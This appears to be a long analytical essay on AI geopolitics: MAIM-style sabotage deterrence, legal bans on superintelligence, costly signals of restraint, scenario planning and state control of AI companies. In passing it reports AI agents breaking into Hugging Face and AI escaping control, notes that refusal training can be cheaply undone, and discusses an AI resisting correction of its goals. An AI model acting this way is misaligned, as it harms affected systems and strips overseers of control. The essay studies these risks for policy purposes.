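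Proponents of MAIM also say that delay may be enough, because the strategy is meant to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on something more stable. A six-month delay would be useful if the two sides spent it negotiating, but less so if the victim spent it moving its computers to safer places.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to prevent Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* reported in November 2026 that American and Israeli attempts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away its programme had not yet succeeded. By then the countries had fought a major war.

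Iran is an imperfect test because centrifuges fit inside a mountain more easily than the largest data centres do, and years of sabotage may have usefully delayed its nuclear programme. But Iran was a much weaker opponent than China or the United States would be, and it could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Its case is therefore better evidence that sabotage delays a determined state than that it deters one.

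### The danger of war

RAND's Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) replied to the proposal within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later restated their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the proposal's most severe threat wasn't believable. They also argued that intelligence about a rival's progress wouldn't be good enough to justify starting a war. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other with something close to paranoia.

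Cyberattacks are a more believable threat, but not necessarily a safe one. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the first Trump administration suggested it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might prefer risking American dominance to risking nuclear war. The United States could encourage this by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage and moving its projects underground. Wildeford and Delaney don't think this strategy would obviously be riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks clear red lines.

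Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might start a war if it lost hope of stealing its rivals' models or disrupting their work. They say MAIM would give such a country options milder than war and more warning. They also deny that threatening sabotage is aggressive, arguing that the state seeking total dominance provokes the confrontation.

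Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. Nuclear peace depended on each side knowing that a first strike could not disarm the other. MAIM instead requires both sides to keep their projects vulnerable and prepare to strike first.

A commenter defending MAIM below Wildeford and Delaney's essay argued that destroying a rival's AI project does not generally stop the rival from destroying yours, because its missiles and hackers are elsewhere. The attacker therefore can't expect to end up better off, which removes much of the temptation to strike first. This seems right for now, but it would become less true if armed forces relied on AI to launch or stop cyberattacks, because striking first would then also damage the rival's ability to respond.

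The stand-off may also become more dangerous as AI improves. A superintelligence might be able to block sabotage, as Rehman and colleagues pointed out, so each state would want to act before its rival's system became that capable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and secret sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. States would lose the less severe options that were supposed to give them time to back down.

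### When the prize outweighs the threat

Rehman and colleagues also doubted that a believable threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

Simple arithmetic shows the problem. Let *V* be the value of winning, *K* the cost of the project and *s* the chance that sabotage stops it for good. A state that abandons the race gets 0, while a state that continues can expect:

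(1 − *s*) × *V* − *K*

If *V* is 100 and *K* is 5, the state should continue unless sabotage has at least a 95 per cent chance of success. If the chance is 60 per cent, the state can expect to gain 35 by continuing. To deter it, its rival would have to threaten further damage worth more than 35, probably to targets unrelated to AI.

Deterrence by denial works by convincing a rival that its project will fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens enough harm that success wouldn't be worth it. Abecassis thinks mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) would have to rely on punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

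Some critics go further and treat the value of superintelligence as potentially infinite. Racing then looks better than restraint as long as sabotage has any chance of failing, so no threat of sabotage could produce a stable stand-off. But if careful, joint development also had some chance of producing superintelligence, its expected value would be infinite too, and the calculation would give no reason to prefer racing. Many people also regard the destruction of humanity as infinitely bad, and there is no meaningful way to add an infinite loss to an infinite gain.

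With finite numbers, the answer depends on the state's alternatives to racing. Suppose a slow, joint programme had a 60 per cent chance of giving each country half the prize of 100. That would be worth 30 to each, slightly less than the 35 from racing. But if a quarter of the racing projects that escaped sabotage ended in a catastrophe worth −100, racing would be worth only 15. A stable arrangement is therefore possible, but it depends on a believable offer to share the benefits and fear of losing control, as well as sabotage.

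Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same point to explain how deterrence could lead to cooperation. They doubt that a state would race regardless of the consequences if it expected its rivals to escalate, and they think states would be more willing to sign an agreement if it could be enforced. Root's model is less encouraging, since both countries choose sabotage when they play only once. Martin and Kelly argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (November 2026) that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

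Delaney estimates how likely the prediction is to come true in the case of an American lead:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |
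| All three | About 25% |

These estimates are one researcher's judgements, and small changes to them affect the result considerably. Raising each by ten points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 per cent. Even at 39 per cent, a government should not count on MAIM to prevent a race.

Mazarr reports that neither government appears to think in these terms yet. American officials assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead, while Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. However, he wrote several months before METR published its November findings, which changed many forecasts and may have changed some governments' views too.

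### Recognising a rival's superintelligence

The atomic bomb was comparatively easy to detect. The United States learned of the first Soviet test in 1949 from radioactive particles caught by paper filters on American and British weather aircraft, Iskander Rehman writes in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. Some senior American officials still refused to believe their monopoly was over until they saw more evidence.

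Rehman doubts that anything like those filters will exist for superintelligence. A new system gives off no distinctive particles, and an AI that improves itself may look from the outside like any other busy data centre. He expects people to recognise superintelligence slowly, perhaps some time after it arrives, especially if it doesn't resemble human intelligence.

Better spying would not entirely solve this problem, because experts disagree even about systems they can test, as they did over whether GPT-6 Astra was an AGI. If Chinese spies had stolen a complete copy of that model before its release, analysts in Beijing could have run every available test and still disagreed about whether it was an AGI.

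An AI system can be superhuman at some tasks and weak at others, which makes it even harder to judge when to sabotage it. A state that waited for a system to become superhuman at everything could miss the abilities that threatened it most, such as automating AI research or finding flaws in military software.

For deterrence, watching for particular abilities or activities makes more sense than watching for "AGI" or "superintelligence". Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat to attack any country that builds "AGI" would be too vague to guide anyone's behaviour. Automated AI research is a more specific target for monitoring, but outsiders would still have to find out what was happening inside a company.

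Abecassis would put the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them in data centres. Inspectors can count chips without deciding how intelligent a program is, and a state that noticed a forbidden data centre under construction might have months to object before anyone trained a dangerous model there. But a limit on chips would also stop or delay many useful systems, and it could miss a breakthrough that needed few chips, as DeepSeek's success suggests.

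## Limits, restraint and hedging: what states could do

Several lawmakers have tried to define superintelligence in law and ban it, rather than limit chips. Governments also have to decide what to promise their rivals and how to plan when nobody knows how far AI will advance.

### Definitions in law

The European Union's AI Act regulates general systems without banning them. It defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how its developer sells it. This definition leaves a lot to judgement, so the European Commission added a rule of thumb in 2025. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 calculations and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must then document it for regulators and for companies that build on it. If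 the training took more than 10^25 calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must also test for serious dangers and reduce them.

The type of output matters because some narrow models take a great deal of computing power to train. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took about 10^24 calculations, ten times the Commission's threshold. It generates proteins instead of text, so it falls outside the rule.

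In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would go much further. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as either a system whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition also includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

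The word "match" extends the ban to AGI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors announced their plan on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI's president was right that the AGI era had begun with that model, the bill would forbid it.

The bill would also ban any system with a "precursor characteristic", meaning any of six listed traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Another is getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions.

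The sponsors themselves said in a press release that today's models can hack computers and automate research. Reason, a libertarian magazine, concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading models already in use. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs. Both could be right, because a ban on every leading general model would still leave thousands of specialised ones. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" that targets only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. That bill would still have to distinguish AI that helps researchers from AI that replaces them, and the current bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once, without defining it.

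Other proposals use a narrower definition or rely more on testing. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, defines superintelligence by long-term autonomous operation together with superhuman performance, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills. This definition is closer to the usual one. The bill would set up a government testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a draft published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety tests before anyone uses dangerous systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a British bill also seeks a ban.

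In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a test of whether an AI system combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that is strong in only one or two of these would face lighter rules. Aguirre does not want developers to build superhuman systems that are strong in all three, because those could replace people instead of helping them. He would also cap the computing power that any model may use. He would count every digital calculation that could have changed the model's output, including those used to train a distilled model's teacher, so distillation would not get around the cap.

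### A protein model and a coding agent

Two familiar kinds of system show where these tests differ.

| Test | Protein-folding model | General coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not general-purpose | Contains a general-purpose model, whose developer has extra duties |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not superintelligence, but possibly a banned precursor | Probably a banned precursor |
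| Aguirre's test | Strong only in intelligence, so lightly regulated | Strong in all three, so strictly controlled |

A protein-folding model cannot match people across a broad range of tasks, so it is not a superintelligence under any of these definitions. But knowing a protein's shape could help someone design a toxin, and helping to design biological weapons is on the American bill's list. Read literally, the bill might ban a medical research tool because of that one trait. The sponsors presumably do not intend this, and an explicit exemption for narrow systems would probably prevent it.

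The coding agent is a harder case. It has all three of Aguirre's properties, since it can work alone for hours, programs better than most people, and contains a language model that can discuss almost anything. If a company replaced that model with one trained only on computer code, the agent would no longer be general and would face lighter rules. Yet it might still be able to automate AI research, the ability most likely to start an intelligence explosion. The American bill would cover this agent, but only because its list of traits is so broad that it covers much else too.

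A law could ban superintelligence and still allow most narrow AI. The difficult cases are general systems that people already rely on, and narrow systems that are very good at building AI. A cap on computing power avoids some of these difficulties, but it would have to fall over time. If developers halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every year, then in three years they could build a model under today's cap that would now take eight times as much computation.

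The US government has meanwhile made the word "superintelligence" less useful. President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake, according to Roll Call. The executive order renaming AI followed a week later. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. A court would apply whatever definition a ban contained, so the new name need not affect a carefully written law.

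The word "superintelligence" can still confuse people outside a courtroom. Trump also told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins." A Chinese official who heard this could not tell whether the United States was planning to sell more chatbots or, far more alarmingly, racing to build a machine that surpassed humanity.

### Mutual restraint and resilience

A domestic ban would do little to reassure a country that feared a rival would keep developing superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's bill would direct the government to seek international agreements against it, and Roll Call reports that some people in the technology industry object to any mandatory pause without such an agreement. In the game-theory models, whether that objection is sound depends on how much each side fears catastrophe and trusts the other.

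Mazarr thinks states could become safer without agreeing to stop. His proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, is close to the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would gather as much intelligence as it could about the other's progress and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, each would make its society harder to damage. It could disperse and strengthen its data centres, greatly improve its cybersecurity and train people to run essential services when computers fail. An attacker would then know that its victim could recover and retaliate, just as a country with second-strike forces can.

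Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with no single moment that decides who dominates. He worries more about separate dangers that build up, such as a terrorist's pathogen, attacks on infrastructure or an AI system that escapes control. Early in 2026 he thought the first of these dangers might come within months. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and by November British officials had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks. Better defences help against such dangers whoever causes them, whereas threatening to sabotage Chinese data centres would not stop a criminal gang elsewhere.

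Some parts of the plan conflict with others. If China hides its data centres to protect them, American analysts will know less about what happens inside and have more reason to be alarmed. Trying to keep level can also look like racing. Suppose each country would accept being three months behind, but can judge its rival's position only to within six months. To be safe, each would have to keep advancing until it seemed three months ahead, which the other would probably see as an attempt to win.

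### Promises that a dominant state would keep

A frightened rival may not believe a promise not to attack, because making one requires no sacrifice. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten another country's survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. They do not claim that such dominance is possible, but fear of it could lead a rival to start a war, which the promise is meant to prevent.

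They consider four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when a state pays and whether it can avoid paying.

| Signal | When the state pays | Can it avoid the cost by keeping its promise? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Moving troops during a crisis |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Maintaining a military base abroad |
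| Reducible costs | Now | It gets some or all of the money back | Assets held by a third party |

Sunk costs are a poor signal of peaceful intent here, because an aggressive state would accept them too. Suppose a peaceful state values avoiding war until it has superintelligence at 40, and a state that plans to dominate the world values it at 100. If a signal costs 10, both gain by sending it, and the aggressive state gains more, so a rival can't use the signal to tell them apart. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

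A state can tie its hands by making a public promise. This can in principle separate states that intend to keep the promise from those that don't, because only a state that breaks its word loses its reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if they thought the United States had gained from it. A state that dominated the world would also have less reason to care what other governments thought.

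Patell and Guest find reducible costs more promising. The United States could place valuable assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if the country kept its promise. The assets would have to be worth more than the gains from dominance, which could be enormous. Their value relative to the economy could also shrink. If AI doubled the size of the American economy every three years, assets worth a tenth of the economy today would be worth little more than 1 per cent of it after nine years. A dominant state might also take the assets back from the third party.

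Even a sincere promise may not last, because governments and the people in them change. Patell and Guest call this the type-shift problem. An American president might sincerely intend restraint, but China would have to worry that the next president might not, or that overwhelming power might change the current one's intentions. Regular diplomacy helps a little, since it lets China check whether American intentions have changed.

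These objections are strongest if the rival is certain that the United States will gain complete dominance, but real governments are less sure. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such dominance is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States will achieve it if so, and a 40 per cent chance that Washington would then use it to destroy China's independence. The overall chance of China losing its independence this way is 10 per cent. If signals of restraint cut the last figure to 20 per cent, the overall chance falls to 5 per cent. That might be low enough to make a preventive war look foolish, even if China still did not think the United States was harmless.

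Patell and Guest point to a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of the best chance of winning. It gave up a possible advantage because it judged war to be the greater danger.

### Guarantees built into AI

A stronger approach, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would make aggression impossible. Developers might build AI that lacks the most threatening abilities, such as designing new superweapons, or AI that has those abilities but refuses to use them against another country, even on the president's orders. They could try to produce this refusal by writing respect for national sovereignty into a model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave.

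Developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably. Users have repeatedly got models to do things their makers tried to prevent, and anyone with a copy of a model can often undo its refusal training quite cheaply. China would therefore need to know that the Americans had not altered the model after an inspection. It would also need to be sure that no other powerful model was running in a secret data centre.

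Ordinary research creates another loophole. An AI that refused to design weapons might still invent a better underwater sensor for studying fish, which a navy could use to hunt submarines. To close this loophole, developers would have to block a lot of useful science.

The guarantee would also have to hold when the AI helped build its successor. In principle, each system could refuse to help unless the next one had the same restriction. But the AI would then have to resist changes to some of its goals, and safety researchers generally want people to be able to correct an AI's goals if they turn out to be wrong. Patell and Guest warn that someone could also use the method to lock in bad principles permanently.

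Less ambitious measures may be more useful for now. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, from Drexler's newsletter AI Prospects, suggests that rivals start with joint work on safety standards, defensive technology and ways to verify agreements. Inspectors could check particular claims about a weapon without learning how it works. The rivals could keep competing in the meantime and move towards defensive weapons later.

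The essay argues that uncertainty favours this approach, because no state can be confident of winning an AI arms race. A state that did become confident might be in more danger, since a rival that saw it was about to lose could take desperate action. This is plausible, but a government that cannot tell whether it is ahead may also speed up just in case.

### Eight possible worlds

Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the government, offer a way to plan without relying on a single forecast. Their Foreign Affairs article, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asks whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to build the most advanced systems. Answering yes or no to each question gives eight possible worlds.

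| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | Is China racing? | What the United States might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Consider an emergency national project, tighten export controls and negotiate about loss of control |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Protect its lead, slow down for safety and reassure other countries |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Race defensively and prepare for AI-assisted attacks |
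| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Invest steadily in research, factories and adoption |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | Concentrate on safety and on benefits such as new medicines |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Spread American systems abroad quickly |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Let commercial demand guide investment |

The matrix shows why people who agree about the facts of a policy may disagree about whether it is wise, since they may have different worlds in mind. Export controls on chips, for example, are among the most important measures in World 1, but in World 7 they do little good and could even slow the spread of American systems.

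Sullivan and Feldman recommend that a government choose the world it thinks most likely and then check how each policy would work in the others. It should prefer policies that help in several worlds or that it can reverse. The intelligence agencies would keep updating the probabilities.

A government can be wise to prepare for an emergency project even when it should not start one. Suppose World 1 has a 10 per cent chance of being the real one. An emergency project would be worth 100 in World 1 and would waste 20 in any other world, so its expected value is 10 − 18, or −8. Now suppose that plans, trained staff and spare electricity would cost 1 and let the government start the project later if it had to, which would be worth 60 in World 1. These preparations have an expected value of 6 − 1, or 5.

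One world in the table can turn into another. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was not racing, China would start to race almost immediately, turning World 2 into World 1. American policy also affects how easily China can catch up, so the US government partly chooses which world it will face.

More seriously, the matrix has no question about whether people could control a superintelligence. World 2 includes an American monopoly on superintelligence whether or not the system follows instructions, but the two cases would call for very different policies. Sullivan and Feldman suggest adding a question about control if superintelligence comes within reach. Several forecasters now think it could arrive before 2030, so it would be sensible to add the question now.

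### RAND's strategies for an uncertain future

RAND's 2018 study of nuclear war sorted the possibilities for AI into four futures. RAND has recently focused more on what a government should do before it knows which future it is in.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should be prepared to get through the transition to AGI, however that transition unfolds. They would make data centres and the rest of the AI industry harder to disrupt, and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is not meant to win the race or to slow it. Like Mazarr, they draw on the Cold War idea that a country that can survive an attack has less reason to strike first.

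A RAND paper from September 2026 proposes a broader strategy called Freedom of Action. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises it in issue 473 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. The government would keep itself able to choose among seven strategies by investing in AI safety, ways to monitor AI development and verify agreements, reform of its security institutions, and emergency plans.

| Strategy | What the United States would do |
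|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress rivals |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a group of countries that includes China |
| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, gradual release and plans for recovery |
| Moratorium | Seek a worldwide halt above set thresholds, with verification |
| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and stop foreign projects, by force if necessary |
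| Continuity of society | Build protected settlements in case everything else fails |
| Acceleration | Trust markets and rapid trial and error to make AI safe |

The choice depends on five uncertainties: how close AI is to becoming too dangerous, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether one country could gain a decisive advantage, whether states can agree to restrain themselves, and whether they can suppress one another's programmes. If AI is about to become dangerous and restraint is possible, for example, a moratorium looks attractive. If states can't agree on restraint but can suppress one another's programmes, deterrence becomes more plausible. Unlike the eight-world matrix, this list includes whether people can live safely with the technology.

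States may not be able to keep every option open, though. A moratorium becomes harder to arrange as more companies learn to build dangerous systems, and a country that keeps developing AI while it waits for better information is partly choosing acceleration. Clark thinks the United States is already doing roughly that, and compares it to spending all one's money on a car's engine and none on seatbelts or brakes.

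Some investments would be useful under nearly any strategy. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) call for such "no-regret" steps because they think American policy has concentrated on the technology and neglected wider changes to the country. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) likewise treats resilience as part of competing well. Better cybersecurity is one such investment, since it would help against a superintelligence, a foreign spy or an amateur hacker with a stolen password.

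### The Two Moonshots exercises

RAND has also tested how people might choose under pressure. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advised an imaginary US president. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a performance threshold it considered AGI, and asked for direct government support.

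Participants had to decide whether either claim was believable, and their view of what AGI was determined how much time they had. Those who expected it to give the first country to develop it a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if that meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Many recommended more investment and looser energy regulations, and some saw opportunities to give companies secret government data.

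Everybody in the exercises received the same scenario, so the results show how strongly a person's prior beliefs about AGI affect their advice, though they cannot predict what a real president would do. A government that waited for a crisis to decide what it meant by AGI would have to settle the definition while responding to the crisis. Participants wanted officials to be able to assess claims about AGI quickly, which would also have been useful in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

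RAND's *The Strategist's Dilemma* uses a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Nagel to explain the split between the participants. Some reasons apply to everyone, such as the badness of suffering, while others come from a person's own role or commitments. A president has a special duty to protect Americans, but human extinction would be bad for everybody. Nagel thought that reasoning could not remove the tension between the two kinds, so better information about AI might narrow the participants' disagreement without ending it.

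### American and Chinese investment

Many analysts describe American spending on the most advanced models and China's emphasis on applications as different bets. Even if superintelligence comes soon, the American bet should succeed only if rivals can't easily copy the result.

Most American investment in AI comes from the private sector. Investors put more than $109 billion into American AI in 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, while the federal government budgeted about $3.3 billion for non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The government supports AI companies through export controls, tax credits and public encouragement, but Sullivan and Feldman emphasise that it does not decide what they build.

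China is also working on general models. It produced 15 notable AI models in 2024, compared with 40 from the United States and three from Europe, and Alibaba has said that it intends to reach superintelligence. American companies are pursuing adoption too, and have sold AI to huge numbers of people and to the Pentagon.

China's emphasis on applications may also result from a shortage of chips. The United States had about five times as much computing power for AI as China in 2025, so if American companies devoted a fifth of theirs to training the most advanced models, China would need all of its own to match them. A country in that position might concentrate on applications even if its leaders believed superintelligence was close.

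The sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China could help settle whether Chinese companies emphasize applications by choice or because they lack chips. If they use the extra chips mainly for much larger training runs, a shortage was probably holding them back. If they use them mainly to run existing models in factories and hospitals, the emphasis on applications looks more like a choice. For now, the two countries' approaches differ in degree, and it is unclear how much of the difference either government intended.

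### How far a government can command a company

Every plan for restraint or mobilisation depends on a government being able to control the companies that build AI. The United States tested this on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. An executive order that same month had described government access to unreleased models as voluntary and ruled out a licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

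The order is good evidence that Washington can quickly take a product off the market, but weaker evidence that it could stop an intelligence explosion, because a company can use a model in its own research without selling it. To prevent that internal use, officials would have to know what was running in the company's data centres and have the legal power to switch it off.

Forcing a company to build something is even harder. Sullivan and Feldman think that in World 1 the government might need to expand its use of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. The testing programme in S. 2938 would go further by drawing up options that include nationalisation, according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki. But a government that took over a laboratory would still depend on its researchers, who could resign.

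The government also depends on the companies it tries to discipline. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while it was using the company's model, Claude, in the war with Iran. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the declaration an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other companies, and warns that heavy-handed control could slow innovation and damage foreign trust in American technology.

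The June order could strengthen Chinese military researchers' belief that private AI is at Washington's disposal. Patell and Guest note that these researchers already treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. The order may also persuade China that Washington could make American companies obey at least part of an agreement. It showed customers elsewhere, such as a hospital in Brazil, that they can lose access to an American model for 19 days. They would not face that risk with a Chinese model they had downloaded, which could matter a great deal if influence depends on whose AI other countries use.
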